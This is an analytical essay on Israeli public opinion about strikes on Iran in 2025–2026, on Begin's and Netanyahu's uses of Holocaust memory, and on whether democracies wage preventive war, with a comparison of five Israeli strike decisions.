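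Israelis were not much cooler towards a strike by Israel alone, so a dislike of acting without the Americans does not by itself explain their answers. INSS's *Findings of the National Security Survey* (2026) found in February that 50.5% supported an independent Israeli attack if Washington signed a deal with Iran that ruled out an American one. The likely reason is that the polls offered different alternatives. People who declined to join an American attack could expect the Americans to bomb Iran anyway, whereas in the INSS question nobody would bomb Iran unless Israel did. Someone who wanted the nuclear sites destroyed, preferably by somebody else, could consistently say no to the first question and yes to the second.

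In June 2026, after the United States and Iran had signed their memorandum, 52% of respondents to an INSS poll favoured military action against Iran even at the cost of a confrontation with Trump. Two-thirds thought the memorandum was bad for Israel, and only 12% thought Trump was highly committed to Israel's security. Accepting a confrontation with Trump does not necessarily mean accepting a war without American aircraft and interceptors, and 58% doubted that Israel could do much on its own judgment when the two governments disagreed.

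Support was lower by late summer. i24NEWS's *Israeli public divided on preemptive Iran strike, trust in government remains low* (2026) reported at the end of July that 42% favoured a pre-emptive strike and 46% opposed it. A few days later, Kul al-Arab's *43% من الإسرائيليين يؤيدون حربا على إيران بدون موافقة ترامب* (2026) put support for a war without Trump's approval at 43%. Arab 48's *بعد نحو 3 سنوات على الحرب* (2026) reported that 40% supported an Israeli-initiated attack and 46% opposed it in a September INSS poll.

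The September question, as reported, did not mention a quarrel with Trump, so on wording alone it should have drawn more support than the June question. Support was instead 12 points lower, which suggests a real fall. It dropped from 75% to 61% among coalition voters and from 44% to 27% among opposition voters.

### The surveys of June 2025

Three pollsters began interviewing within three days of Israel's attack of 13 June 2025, Operation Rising Lion, and got similar results. INSS's *The Israeli Public and the Campaign Against Iran* (2025) found 73% in favour and 18% against. The Hebrew University (2025) found 70% and 16%. The Israel Democracy Institute's *“Rising Lion” Survey* (2025) found that 92% of Jews supported the attack, including 10% who objected to its timing.

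About 65% to 68% of Arab citizens opposed the attack, and 11% or 12% supported it without reservation. The gap between Jewish and Arab opinion is hard to see in national totals because Jews make up more than four-fifths of the weighted samples of adults.

The Jewish public also trusted the reasons for attacking Iran more than the reasons for renewing the fighting in Gaza that spring. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, which used INSS data, 18% of the public and under 10% of Jews called the decision to attack Iran primarily political, compared with 54% and 46% for the decision on Gaza.

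Questions about Netanyahu himself drew less favourable answers. In a survey by the Israel Democracy Institute (2025), about two-thirds of Jews said his motives for attacking at that time were mainly security-related, while two-thirds of Arabs said they were mainly political. Some people evidently thought the attack was justified but still suspected his motives. The generals had endorsed the decision, and far more Israelis trusted them than trusted him.

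Israelis approved of the campaign without expecting it to succeed completely. Only 9% told INSS that it would remove the nuclear threat entirely, though half thought it would remove most of the threat. About 70% worried about how the war would develop, and 47% thought the government had no plan for ending it, while 41% thought it did.

In the same survey 61% said Israel should aim to topple the Iranian regime as well as end the nuclear threat. A week later, after American bombers had joined in, INSS's *Rising Lion Survey* asked what Israel should do next. Only 22% wanted to continue until the regime fell, while 42% wanted to intensify the attacks on nuclear and military targets and 32% wanted to stop as soon as possible. The Foreign Policy Research Institute reads these answers as a growing appetite for achievements. But far fewer people chose regime change when it was one of three options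 than when they could endorse it alongside ending the nuclear threat. About 65% also favoured a nuclear agreement that protected Israel's security.

### The rally and how long it lasted

Political scientists call a short-lived rise in support for leaders and institutions at the start of a conflict a rally effect. INSS regularly asks about trust, so its surveys track two of these rises. The table gives the percentage of respondents who expressed high trust.

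| INSS survey | Army | Government | Netanyahu |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 75.5 | 21 | 26 |
| 15–16 June 2025, first days of war | 82 | 30 | 35 |
| July 2025 | – | – | 30 |
| 17–22 February 2026 | 76 | 30 | 34 |
| 1–2 March 2026, first days of war | 79 | 34 | 38 |
| 9–10 April 2026, ceasefire | 78 | 30 | 32 |
| September 2026 | 73 | 27 | 31 |

In June 2025 trust in the chief of staff rose even more, from 56% to 69%. The share who thought solidarity in Israeli society had strengthened rose from 30% in March to 48%. The Foreign Policy Research Institute says that trust in the army, the government and their leaders soon fell back to its earlier level. It blames the war in Gaza, where seven soldiers died the day after the ceasefire with Iran. Trust in Netanyahu was 30% in July, still four points above May, but sampling error could account for a difference that small.

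Even at the rally's peak, little more than a third of the public trusted Netanyahu. The second rally was about half the size of the first and came almost entirely from his own side. Between February and March 2026, trust in him rose from 71% to 79% among coalition voters and from 8% to 9% among opposition voters. Although 77% of opposition voters supported the new war, they did not change their minds about the prime minister, which helps explain why his coalition stayed well short of a majority in most polls.

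### From approval to disappointment in 2026

The Israel Democracy Institute surveyed Israelis just before and just after the attack of 28 February 2026. It published the results in *Public Opinion Pre-War and in Week One of Operation Roaring Lion* (2026), which uses the Israeli name for the war. Before the attack, 53% of Jews supported joining an American attack, and afterward 93% supported the operation. On the left, most had wanted to wait for an Iranian attack, but 76% supported the operation once it began. Support among Arab citizens was 29% before and 26% after.

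Support rose 40 points in about a week, but the two surveys asked different questions. Before the war, 41% of Jews wanted Israel to fight only if Iran attacked it. By the second survey, Iranian missiles were falling on Israel, so their condition had in a sense been met, even though Israel had struck first. Adding this 41% to the 53% gives 94%, almost exactly the support the institute then found. Many Jews may therefore have kept the same opinion while circumstances changed. This explanation does not work for Arab citizens. About 59% of them had accepted a response to an Iranian attack, but few saw the joint operation as such a response.

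Other pollsters also found majority support in March, though its size varied. INSS's *Findings of the Flash Survey on Operation Roaring Lion* put support at 80.5%. A Jewish People Policy Institute survey, reported by Israel National News (2026), found that 72% thought the decision to attack was correct, 13% thought it was wrong, and 14% said it was too early to judge. JNS's *Israeli Jewish support for Iran operation holds above 90%* reported that support among Jewish Israelis was still a little over 90% in mid-March.

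Israelis lost faith in the campaign's results much faster than in the decision to strike. At the start, 62.5% expected it to do significant damage to Iran's nuclear program. By mid-March 48% did, and at the ceasefire in April, when INSS asked whether it had done so, 30.5% said yes. The share who believed the war would seriously harm the regime fell from 69% to 31% over the same period. A post-ceasefire survey carried by the Jewish Virtual Library found that 10% considered the campaign a significant success and 32% a failure. Most of its respondents had also been surveyed at the start of the war, so it shows changes of opinion more reliably than the other surveys.

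Some 61% opposed the April ceasefire, but not all of them were necessarily eager to keep fighting. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Flash Survey on the Iran Ceasefire, April 2026* (2026) asked people how they felt when they heard the news. About 38% of Jews were unhappy, 26% were relieved and a third were neither. In the same week, INSS found that 70% of Jews opposed the ceasefire. Many opponents apparently thought it was a bad deal but were not sorry to leave the shelters.

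By June, more Israelis thought that Iran had won the war (37%) than that Israel had (15%). By September, 23% named Israel as the winner, 12% named Iran and 60% said the war had ended without a decision. Israelis had also become more worried about an Iranian bomb, the danger the war was meant to remove. They put its likelihood at 36% in February and 43% in July, according to INSS's *Iran Acquires Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

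After the June 2025 war, 61% of Israelis expected that Israel would need to fight Iran again within a year, and it did. The share expecting another round within a year was 73% in April 2026 and 68% in September. Only 40% in September supported an attack started by Israel, so at least 28% of the public expected another war but did not support Israel starting one.

### Whether opinion led the leaders

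Before the 2026 war, Israelis were split roughly in half on joining an American attack on Iran, and Netanyahu had already urged Trump to launch one. Support reached four-fifths only after the bombing began, so the public seems to have followed its leaders. The evidence for June 2025 is weaker, because the three large surveys began after the attack and cannot show how many of its supporters had wanted it beforehand. The government had also been hiding its plans, so voters could not press for or against them.

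In 2012 the public shared the security chiefs' and Washington's doubts about a strike, but by the participants' accounts, voters played little part in stopping it. Public opinion may have mattered indirectly. After June 2025, Netanyahu could reasonably predict that most Jewish Israelis would support a strike once it began, whatever they had told pollsters a month earlier. A leader who expects that has less reason to follow polls taken beforehand.

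He also had reason to consider the views of his own voters rather than those of the whole country. In September 2026, 61% of coalition supporters favoured an attack, which may be why he made Iran central to his campaign although most Israelis did not favour a new war. He may have been shaping his voters' views, following them, or both. The surveys cannot show which, because they were taken months apart, with different questions and mostly different respondents.

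The polls also cannot show why people rallied, because different motives would produce the same answer. Jews under missile fire may have approved because they accepted the government's intelligence, trusted the air force, or felt it was disloyal to criticise a war already under way.

Israelis' views of their leaders' motives are equally hard to determine. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Israel at War* found that during the 2026 war most Jews again thought Netanyahu acted for security reasons, while most Arabs thought his reasons were personal. In August Kul al-Arab reported that 54% of Israelis thought political leaders based national security decisions on domestic politics, while 42% thought they based them on security. The harsher answer could reflect disappointment with the war, or the broader question, which covered every security decision and not just the attack on Iran. Netanyahu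 reportedly tried to strike just before the October election. A strike then would have tested that suspicion, but none took place, so the surveys cannot show whether Israelis would have rallied a third time.

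## Holocaust memory and the language of existential threat

Menachem Begin lost his parents and his brother in the Holocaust, and in June 1981 he defended the bombing of Osirak as preventing another. Benjamin Netanyahu was comparing Iran with Nazi Germany by 2006, and two days before the 2026 election he shared a warning of a "second Holocaust". Such language could reflect a sincere belief that shaped how these men judged the danger. It could also be a way to win over ministers and voters, or to discredit doubters.

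A leader can use the same Holocaust comparison to express a sincere belief, to persuade voters and to discredit doubters, so it matters when he made it and to whom. If he sincerely believed it, he would probably have said so in private and before he had anything to justify, and his claims would have changed as the intelligence changed. If he wanted to persuade voters, he would probably have used it most when he needed their votes. If he wanted to discredit doubters, he would probably have used it instead of answering their objections.

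### Begin before and after the raid

In May 1981, before the raid, Begin told a group of American Jews what the Holocaust had taught him: "if an enemy of our people says he seeks to destroy us, believe him." *'Never Again' is an Israeli promise*, a Jerusalem Post article by a fellow of the Menachem Begin Heritage Center, quotes this remark. It also recounts an aide's memory of driving past a playground with Begin before the raid. Begin asked aloud whether he could ignore the fate of "little Sara-le and Moshe-le", Yiddish names of the kind he had grown up with in Poland.

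*The Begin Phenomenon* (Warshof, 2015) cites a biography in which Begin warned a meeting before the strike that a "giant clock" hung above them, an allusion to a novel by a Holocaust survivor. According to The Jewish Chronicle, he told his military chiefs that he would not be the man "in whose time there will be a second Holocaust". Aides, biographers and journalists reported these private remarks and may have improved the wording, but the remarks are consistent, and Begin made them before he had to defend the raid.

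Begin used the comparison much more freely afterwards. In *From the Soul*, Time's collection of his remarks that week, he asks whether his listeners have heard of the 1.5 million Jewish children who died in the gas chambers. At his press conference he also compared radioactivity with Zyklon B, the gas the Nazis used, to explain why he would never have bombed a running reactor near Baghdad. Time reported that he called the raid a "morally supreme act of national self-defense".

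The Begin government's written announcement, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981), described a "mortal danger" to the people of Israel without mentioning the Holocaust. Begin could make his case without the comparison but chose to add it when he spoke to the public. A week after the raid, he repeated his pledge before 6,000 Holocaust survivors at the Western Wall in Jerusalem. The Christian Science Monitor's *The raid and the Holocaust* noted that some foreign observers thought his constant references to the Holocaust were a tasteless bid for sympathy or an "election gambit".

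It is harder to show that the comparison persuaded Begin's ministers. Yosef Burg, who opposed the raid, was born in Dresden and had lived under the Nazis. The Heritage Center's fellow writes that Burg and Yigael Yadin dropped their objections after Begin had them meet the chief of staff and the air force commander, and that the cabinet then approved the raid unanimously. The reported vote of ten to six may have been an earlier one. If this account is right, Begin needed officers to convince two ministers who were already well aware of the Holocaust.

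Ilan Ramon, one of the eight pilots, gave the clearest account of what Holocaust memory meant to someone taking part. In an interview filmed on 27 May 2001 and later described by Israel Hayom, he said he had expected that he might not come back. When other drivers shouted at him on the road after a day's training, he wondered why he should risk his life for them. Then he thought of his mother, who had barely survived Auschwitz, and told himself, "this cannot repeat itself". He was speaking twenty years later, but he was not running for office. His account shows why he was willing to fly, though he did not make the decision to attack.

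### What psychologists make of Begin's choice

Renshon (2006), in *Why Leaders Choose War*, compares Begin's decision with four others, including cases in which leaders rejected preventive war. He looks for six influences:

- the leader's country is losing power relative to its rival
- he assumes that the rival acts in bad faith
- he thinks war is inevitable
- he sees only a brief chance to act
- the situation favours whoever strikes first
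- he thinks in black and white

All six factors are easy to find in Begin's case. He thought an Iraqi bomb would end Israel's military advantage, took Saddam's threats literally, and expected him to use the weapon. The reactor's start-up date made an early attack much safer than a late one. Begin also told reporters that there was "no fault whatsoever on our side". But Peres faced the same start-up date and the same advantage in striking early, so Renshon argues that the individual leader's psychology tips the decision. This fits the disagreement between Begin and Peres, though a researcher who already knows that a leader attacked will easily find a state of mind to explain it.

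*Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* quotes a reading that has the same problem, that for Begin "Hussein was Hitler". If the evidence for this belief comes mostly from the speeches in which he defended the raid, it cannot show that the belief caused the raid. His private remarks are more useful evidence.

Renshon also worked with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on errors that make leaders too ready to fight. In an example from Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, people choose between a certain loss of $890 and a gamble with a 90% chance of losing $1,000 and a 10% chance of losing nothing. Many prefer the gamble, although its average loss is $900. A leader who thinks waiting means certain disaster will likewise be drawn to a risky attack. The Holocaust comparison could have had this effect on Begin by making an uncertain Iraqi bomb feel like a certain loss. Peres, by contrast, feared that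 the raid itself would bring on a disaster.

Kahneman and Renshon also argue that leaders tend to exaggerate their enemies' evil intentions. The captured Iraqi records suggest that Begin exaggerated Saddam's only in part. Saddam's plan to cancel out Israel's nuclear threat and then fight a conventional war seriously endangered Israel, but it was not a plan to murder its population.

### Ben-Gurion's lessons from the same history

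Begin's predecessors drew different policy lessons from the Holocaust. In *The Holocaust and Israel's Domestic, Foreign and Security Policy*, Aronson (2009) explains that David Ben-Gurion, the first prime minister, concluded that Israel would be largely alone for decades and could not survive "even one defeat". He therefore thought it needed foreign allies and, in the long run, an unconventional deterrent, which in practice meant nuclear weapons. He saw no justification for starting a preventive war in the early 1950s, even though many Israelis thought their neighbours had inherited the Nazis' attitude to Jews. He joined the attack on Egypt in 1956 only after France had become an ally.

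Aronson argues that Ben-Gurion refused to let the comparison with the Nazis govern policy, while Begin used it against him for years. Begin called the 1952 reparations agreement with West Germany a deal with the devil. When German engineers were building rockets for Egypt a decade later, he accused Ben-Gurion of collaborating with the enemy because he had not stood up to the West German government. Military intelligence soon established that the rockets had neither guidance systems nor unconventional warheads, but the affair had already damaged Ben-Gurion, and it contributed to his resignation in June 1963.

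Aronson plainly prefers Ben-Gurion to Begin, so his contrast may be too neat. The rocket affair is still the best example of politicians using Holocaust memory to discredit a doubter, because Ben-Gurion was right about the threat and lost politically anyway. The affair also supports the view that Begin meant what he said in 1981. By then Begin had talked about the Holocaust in this way for thirty years, and Aronson finds that even the 1961 trial of Adolf Eichmann did not shift many votes to his party.

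### Netanyahu, from 1938 to the mushroom cloud

In November 2006, as opposition leader, Netanyahu told a conference of American Jewish organisations in Los Angeles, "It's 1938 and Iran is Germany." Germany was rearming in 1938, and Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in the hope of avoiding war. The comparison implies that concessions will not satisfy Iran's rulers, that time is short, and that anyone who wants to negotiate is repeating the mistake of Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister at the time.

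Netanyahu returned to the subject in Washington in March 2012, at the height of his dispute with Obama. He showed his audience a 1944 letter in which American officials refused to bomb Auschwitz, and said that 2012 was not 1944. He used the comparison to explain why Israel could not leave its safety to an American president. When he attacked Iran in June 2025, he told the public, "When enemies vow to destroy you, believe them," which was almost exactly what Begin had said in May 1981.

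On 25 October 2026, two days before the election, Netanyahu posted an AI-generated image of a nuclear explosion over Tel Aviv. The Indian Express's *‘Israel is in existential danger,’ Netanyahu shares AI image of nuclear blast* (2026) reproduced the accompanying text by Yuval Blumberg, a right-wing commentator, which Netanyahu recommended as important. Blumberg dismissed the disputes over conscription and the government's links with Qatar as "one giant smokescreen". He told voters that their hands should tremble before they chose someone else and exposed their families to "a second Holocaust". Netanyahu had also campaigned on the slogan that Israelis must choose between the right and a nuclear bomb, according to the Romanian newspaper Gândul.

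The length of Netanyahu's campaign against Iran's nuclear program suggests that he believes in the danger. He made the Holocaust comparison while in opposition, and in 2011 he tried to win support for a strike that could have ended his career. But his claims about the size of the danger changed with what he needed from his audience. In September 2025 he recalled his promise to stop Iran's nuclear weapons and told the United Nations that "we delivered on that promise" (UN News, 2025). Digi24's *Netanyahu publică o imagine AI cu o explozie nucleară în Tel Aviv*, citing The Times of Israel, reports that he said in March 2026 that Iran could no longer threaten Israel's existence, and that in September he again told the UN that Israel had destroyed Iran's atomic weapons.

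When he wanted credit for his wars, he said the danger had been removed. About a month later he was seeking votes, and he shared the picture of Tel Aviv in flames and presented the danger as at its worst. He claimed that Iran had restarted its program, which could explain some of the change, but very little could have happened in a month to justify so large a change of tone.

Gadi Eisenkot replied that Netanyahu was "threatening Israeli citizens with mass destruction", and Yair Golan, who led the left-wing Democrats, said that the prime minister and his circle had "lost it". Neither disputed that Israel should keep Iran from getting a bomb. The post presented voters' other complaints about the government as trivial, without refuting anything Eisenkot had proposed on Iran. It is the clearest case in the 2026 campaign of using the Holocaust to discredit opponents.

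Some people who do not support Netanyahu also make the comparison. When Trump signed his memorandum with Iran in June 2026, an editor who identified with the opposition compared Trump to Chamberlain, according to New Lines Magazine's *Could Netanyahu’s Iran Obsession Be His Undoing?* (2026).

### Whether an Iranian bomb would threaten Israel's existence

Some of the people who knew most about Iran's program rejected Netanyahu's description. Ehud Barak, then defence minister, said in September 2009 that he did not regard Iran as an existential issue for Israel. Efraim Halevy, a former head of Mossad, said much the same in 2011. That December Tamir Pardo, then its head, told Israeli ambassadors that a nuclear-armed Iran would not necessarily threaten Israel's existence and that people used the term too freely. None of them welcomed an Iranian bomb. Barak spent the three years after his statement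 trying to arrange a strike, so a leader could want to bomb Iran without expecting a second Holocaust.

In 2026, New Lines Magazine reports, Danny Citrinowicz, an Iran analyst at INSS, called it "false" to believe that Iran had been close to a bomb and intended to use it on Israel. The magazine's writer blames Netanyahu's influence over the media for spreading the belief. Citrinowicz also said that Mossad had received about 250 million shekels for a section devoted to Iran and so had little reason to look elsewhere.

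The usual reply is that a small country might not survive a mistake. In 1981 Time set out the military argument that one nuclear strike could destroy all Israel's airbases, and that Israel could not afford to keep aircraft permanently in the air to retaliate. This argument is weaker now because Israel has since bought submarines that foreign analysts believe can launch nuclear missiles. But retaliation would not save the victims of a first strike. Even if deterrence usually works, a single failure could kill a large share of Israelis, because much of the population lives around Tel Aviv.

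The small-country argument strongly supports permanently preventing an Iranian bomb. It gives much weaker support to a raid that only delays one, unless Israel can repeat the raid or expects Iran's government to change in the meantime. Nobody knows the real probability that a nuclear-armed Iran would attack Israel, but if it were one in a thousand each year, the total risk over fifty years would be about 5%, which most people would find intolerable. A raid that delayed the bomb by two years would remove only about 0.2 percentage points of that risk, and it could start a war at once.

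Samuel Pisar, a lawyer who survived Auschwitz and was freed at 16, told a gathering of Holocaust survivors in Jerusalem in June 1981 that Israel saw any nuclear plant in its region as "a new gas chamber". He found this understandable, but warned that it could become "suicidal paranoia" if every threat led to a military strike.

Yehuda Elkana, another Auschwitz survivor, distinguished between survivors who said "never again" and those who said "never again — for us". The Jerusalem Post's *Holocaust Remembrance Day speech by Hod Hasharon mayor sparks controversy* (2025) reports that the mayor quoted Elkana while criticising the war in Gaza, and that the culture minister called the speech "a spit in the face of Holocaust survivors".

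### The same memory with different results

Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007 without any public appeal to the Holocaust. Olmert and his ministers kept the raid secret, so they did not have to persuade voters or discredit public doubters. In *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor*, Wertman considers nuclear weapons in the hands of such enemies the clearest existential threat Israel has faced. The ministers may have thought so too, but they argued mainly about the reactor's start-up date and the risk of war.

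In 2012 Netanyahu relied heavily on Holocaust memory and the language of existential threat, but no strike followed. He did not overcome the generals' account of the risks or Washington's opposition. Supporters and opponents of strikes shared the memory of the Holocaust. Meir Dagan, who led the resistance to a strike on Iran, kept in his office a photograph of his grandfather kneeling before German soldiers shortly before they killed him. Peres, who tried to stop the Osirak raid, lost his grandfather when the Nazis burned a synagogue with Jews inside.

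Pakistan is a harder case to explain, because Begin was prime minister while it was building its enrichment plant. His rule about believing enemies who promise to destroy Israel helps explain why he treated Iraq differently, since Saddam threatened Israel openly and Pakistan was arming against India. The same rule should have applied to Gaddafi, but Begin only joked about a Libyan bomb.

In *All Options on the Table*, Whitlark attributes such differences to the beliefs of individual leaders rather than to institutions. Olmert was prime minister in 2007, when Israel bombed Syria's reactor but not Iran's plants, so his general outlook cannot explain why he chose one target and not the other. He may have judged the two programs differently, but Syria's single reactor was also a much easier target.

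Holocaust memory helps explain why Israeli prime ministers gave so much weight to the worst case and so little to other governments' assurances. Both Begin in 1980 and Netanyahu in 2012 distrusted American assurances. But this memory does not explain which programs Israel bombed or when. Leaders who shared it reached opposite decisions after considering the target, the likely retaliation and the American reaction.

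## Whether democracies wage preventive war

Randall Schweller, an American political scientist, argued in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 after its elected ministers voted to do so. Whether that strike counts against his claim depends on how he defined war and why he expected democracies to hold back.

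### Schweller's argument

A powerful state that sees a rival catching up has a reason to attack while it can still win. Schweller found that authoritarian leaders had often done so, while democratic leaders had coped in other ways. Silverstone (2003), in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?*, sets out the reasons he gave:

- Citizens pay for wars with taxes, military service and lives, so they dislike fighting. They dislike it most when nobody has attacked them and their leaders can offer only a forecast of future danger.
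- Leaders need those citizens' votes. A leader who fights a preventive war can never show what would have happened without it, so voters see its costs but not the disaster it may have averted.
- In some democracies the legislature can block the war.
- Citizens of states founded on individual liberty think it wrong to kill people on the mere assumption that future safety requires it, and a democratic government must eventually follow its citizens' moral values.

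A democracy that is losing power relative to a rival will accommodate the rival, seek allies or build up its own forces, depending on whether the rival is also a democracy.

Schweller cited Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister whom Winston Churchill accused of rearming too slowly against Germany in the 1930s. Baldwin replied that nothing would have made "the loss of the election from my point of view more certain" than asking voters to rearm. Many American scholars and officials took a similar view of preventive war in the early Cold War, according to *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* (2005). President Harry Truman called preventive war "the weapon of dictators", and in 1950 he dismissed the commandant of the Air War College, who had publicly favoured one.

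Silverstone objects that voters dislike the burdens of any war, so only the moral premise sets preventive war apart. This is a little unfair to Schweller, because voters who might accept heavy burdens to repel an invader could refuse them when the danger is uncertain. But the objection shows how much of the argument depends on how voters judge the danger.

Schweller's claim is also narrow. It concerns only Great Powers, and he counted a conflict as a war only if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. He expected democracies to avoid preventive war against strong opponents, but not necessarily against weak ones. Israel is not a Great Power, so its actions cannot strictly refute him. His notes do mention the preventive side of its 1982 invasion of Lebanon and its military spending, which averaged 49.8% of the national budget from 1966 to 1975. They suggest that he saw Israel as a democracy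 under unusual pressure.

Israel is still a fair test of his reasons, because voters in a small country also pay taxes and lose soldiers in war, and their leaders also face elections. If these pressures restrain democratic leaders, they should have restrained Begin and Netanyahu.

### The Sinai campaign of 1956

In *Democracy and Preventive War*, Levy and Gochal (2001) tested the claim on Israel's first war of choice. Israel attacked Egyptian forces in Sinai on 29 October 1956, and the British and French air forces joined in two days later (Golani 2010, *The Sinai War and Suez Crisis, 1956-7*). By most estimates more than 1,000 soldiers died, so the campaign meets Schweller's definition of a war.

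The evidence that the motive was preventive begins in September 1955, when Egypt agreed to buy a large quantity of modern weapons from Czechoslovakia. According to Levy's overview, *Preventive War*, Israeli leaders believed that a "second round" against the Arab states was inevitable, and they had failed to get arms from France or the United States to keep up. In Levy's account, this gave them a reason to attack before Egypt grew stronger. The historian Mordechai Bar-On, who had served on the staff of Moshe Dayan, then the army's chief of staff, also traces the war to the Czech deal. According to Middle East Quarterly, he believes that Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion and his colleagues saw the deal as an enormous gain in power for Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser.

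Ben-Gurion did not attack when the deal became known. In December 1955 the cabinet rejected his proposal to seize the Straits of Tiran, which Egypt had closed to Israeli shipping. He went to war only after France had become an ally. Levy therefore treats the preventive motive as possibly necessary for the war but insufficient to cause it. French support made victory more likely, but it also weakened the preventive motive, because France was by then selling Israel tanks and jets, which reduced the danger that Egypt would pull ahead.

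Laron's *Logic dictates that they may attack when they feel they can win* questions how much Israel had to fear, citing Czechoslovak and Soviet reports that the Egyptian army was having serious trouble absorbing its new weapons. This is strong evidence against the common view that the war was pre-emptive, meaning that Israel expected an Egyptian attack soon. It does much less to weaken the preventive explanation, since a preventive attacker wants to fight before its enemy can use the weapons it has bought.

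Ben-Gurion also wanted to redraw the borders of Jordan and Lebanon, which he proposed at the secret talks with Britain and France. Quillette (2026) counts the campaign among Israel's attempts to rearrange the region. Some historians, including Benny Morris, see the war as a continuation of years of border clashes. *The domestic sources of Israel's decision to launch the 1956 Sinai campaign* (2015) traces it partly to the economic crisis that followed mass immigration. On this account, Ben-Gurion, his party's bosses and the army had different goals, but each thought a war would help achieve them. If so, Israel's domestic politics pushed its leaders towards war, the opposite of what Schweller expected.

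The 1956 Sinai campaign does not by itself settle whether democracies wage preventive war, because nobody can separate the preventive motive from the others. It is better evidence that Ben-Gurion faced little restraint from voters. He told the full government of his plan a day before the attack, and the public, unaware of it, could not object. Many Israelis at the time saw the war as another large reprisal raid, according to the historian Ahron Bregman, quoted in E-International Relations.

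The check on Israel came from abroad. Bass writes in *A Surprise Out of Zion?* that President Dwight Eisenhower was "enraged" and publicly pressed Israel to withdraw from Sinai. In February 1957 his secretary of state threatened sanctions through the UN, according to the Washington Institute, and Israel gave up Sinai.

### A weaker claim, and the American war on Iraq

Writing after the United States invaded Iraq, Levy (2008) concluded in *Preventive War and Democratic Politics* that it is too strong to say democracies never wage preventive war, though he thinks it plausible that they are more constrained than other states. One reason is that the harm from starting a war comes immediately, while the harm from waiting may come under a leader's successor. Democratic leaders are also more likely than authoritarian ones to lose power after a defeat.

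An election can also hasten a preventive strike. Begin hurried to attack Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 partly because he feared that Peres would win the election and leave the reactor alone.

The American debate over Iraq tested whether voters find preventive war immoral. Writing weeks before the invasion, Silverstone reported that 77% of the Senate and 69% of the House of Representatives had voted to authorise force. Most supporters accepted that the danger was hard to prove and not immediate, but they feared that Iraq would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. Opponents mainly argued that Iraq posed no imminent threat. With few exceptions, only liberals objected on moral grounds, and many liberals voted for the war. In surveys, most Americans rejected preventive war in the abstract, but a majority supported war with Iraq.

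Schweller's moral premise can't explain why democracies would show restraint only towards strong opponents, since killing people because of a forecast is no less wrong when they are easy to defeat. If his defenders set Iraq aside as a weak opponent to which his prediction of restraint didn't apply, they are left with an argument about the expected losses from a war. Levy also points out that American leaders used popular fear of an Iraqi bomb to justify the wars of 1991 and 2003, so public concern about a future danger can help a leader who wants to fight.

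### Which nuclear programs states attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, asked when states attack, or seriously consider attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country that does not yet have the bomb. They collected all the cases from 1941 to 2000 and tested statistically which conditions made them more likely. Three did:

- the two countries had fought violently before
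- the country building the program was highly autocratic
- the two governments had divergent foreign policy interests

The estimate for past violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If past conflict made no difference, an estimate that far from zero would turn up by chance only about once in 200 tries. Fox and colleagues (2020) got the same numbers when they reran the analysis with Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code. This checked the arithmetic but did not test whether other reasonable methods would change the result. Attacks remain rare even between old enemies, so the estimate does not mean that an attack is likely.

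The attacker's form of government is not among the three factors. Democracies often appear as attackers in the history Fuhrmann compiles in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. British commandos targeted a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942, and the United States struck Iraqi facilities in 1991, 1993 and 1998. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. Most of these attacks came during or shortly after a war, but Fuhrmann describes Israel's 1981 and 2007 raids as bolts "from the blue".

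Past conflict helps explain Israel's choice of targets. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973. Fuhrmann notes that Israel left Algeria's nuclear plants alone partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. Israel has never fought a major war with Pakistan either. Israel bombed Iran's enrichment plants fourteen months after the two countries began attacking each other openly.

According to Fuhrmann and Kreps, the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation does not deter states from attacking. This is hard to reconcile with Israel's restraint from 2010 to 2012 and with Fuhrmann's own examples. President John F. Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's program, but American officials drew back partly because of the military consequences. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute,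 partly because Indian officials feared condemnation. The discrepancy may arise because the data set includes attacks that governments only considered. Fear of retaliation might strongly deter ministers from carrying out an attack but have little effect on whether they plan one. One has to look at individual decisions to see that difference.

### The five Israeli decisions

| | Iraq, 1981 | Syria, 2007 | Iran, 2010–2012 | Iran, June 2025 | Iran, February 2026 |
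|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Deputy prime minister, other ministers, heads of Mossad and Aman, opposition leader | Barak and Mofaz, over the date only | Heads of the army, Mossad and Shin Bet; doubtful ministers | No open opponent in the final vote | Trump's vice-president and top general |
| Approval | Ministers, reportedly 10–6; Begin largely set the date | Security cabinet, with one abstention; three ministers set the time | None | Security cabinet, by show of hands | Trump decided on 26 February; Israeli law required a vote of ministers |
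| Months to the next Israeli election | Under 1 | 17, though no vote was due until 2010 | Over 24 in 2010, about 3 by late October 2012 | 16 on the legal timetable | 8 |
| What the public knew beforehand | Nothing | Nothing | A great deal, from an open quarrel | Little; officials misled the press | That a joint attack was possible |
| American position | Not told; condemned the raid | Declined to bomb; did not stop Israel | Opposed | Knew, and joined after nine days | Full partner |
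| Expected cost | Lost pilots, a break with Egypt or Washington | War with Syria and Hezbollah | Missiles from Iran and its allies, a break with Washington | Hundreds of rockets, dozens of hits on civilian areas | A few days of bombing before the regime fell |
| Result | Reactor destroyed; Iraq turned to secret work | Reactor destroyed; no retaliation | No strike; tighter sanctions on Iran | Program delayed, perhaps by one to two years | Khamenei killed; the regime survived |

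The timing of Israel's attacks does not fit Schweller's reasoning, which suggests that a leader who feared voters' anger would strike early in his term to give them time to forget. Israel attacked three weeks before one election and eight months before another, and it did not attack in 2010, when no election was near.

The losses a state expects from war fit the record better, since Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program only after Hezbollah had lost most of its strength. One would expect this from Schweller's remark about strong and weak opponents. But it does not show that democracy was the reason, because dictators also prefer weak enemies. Levy notes that weaker states of any kind rarely start preventive wars against stronger ones.

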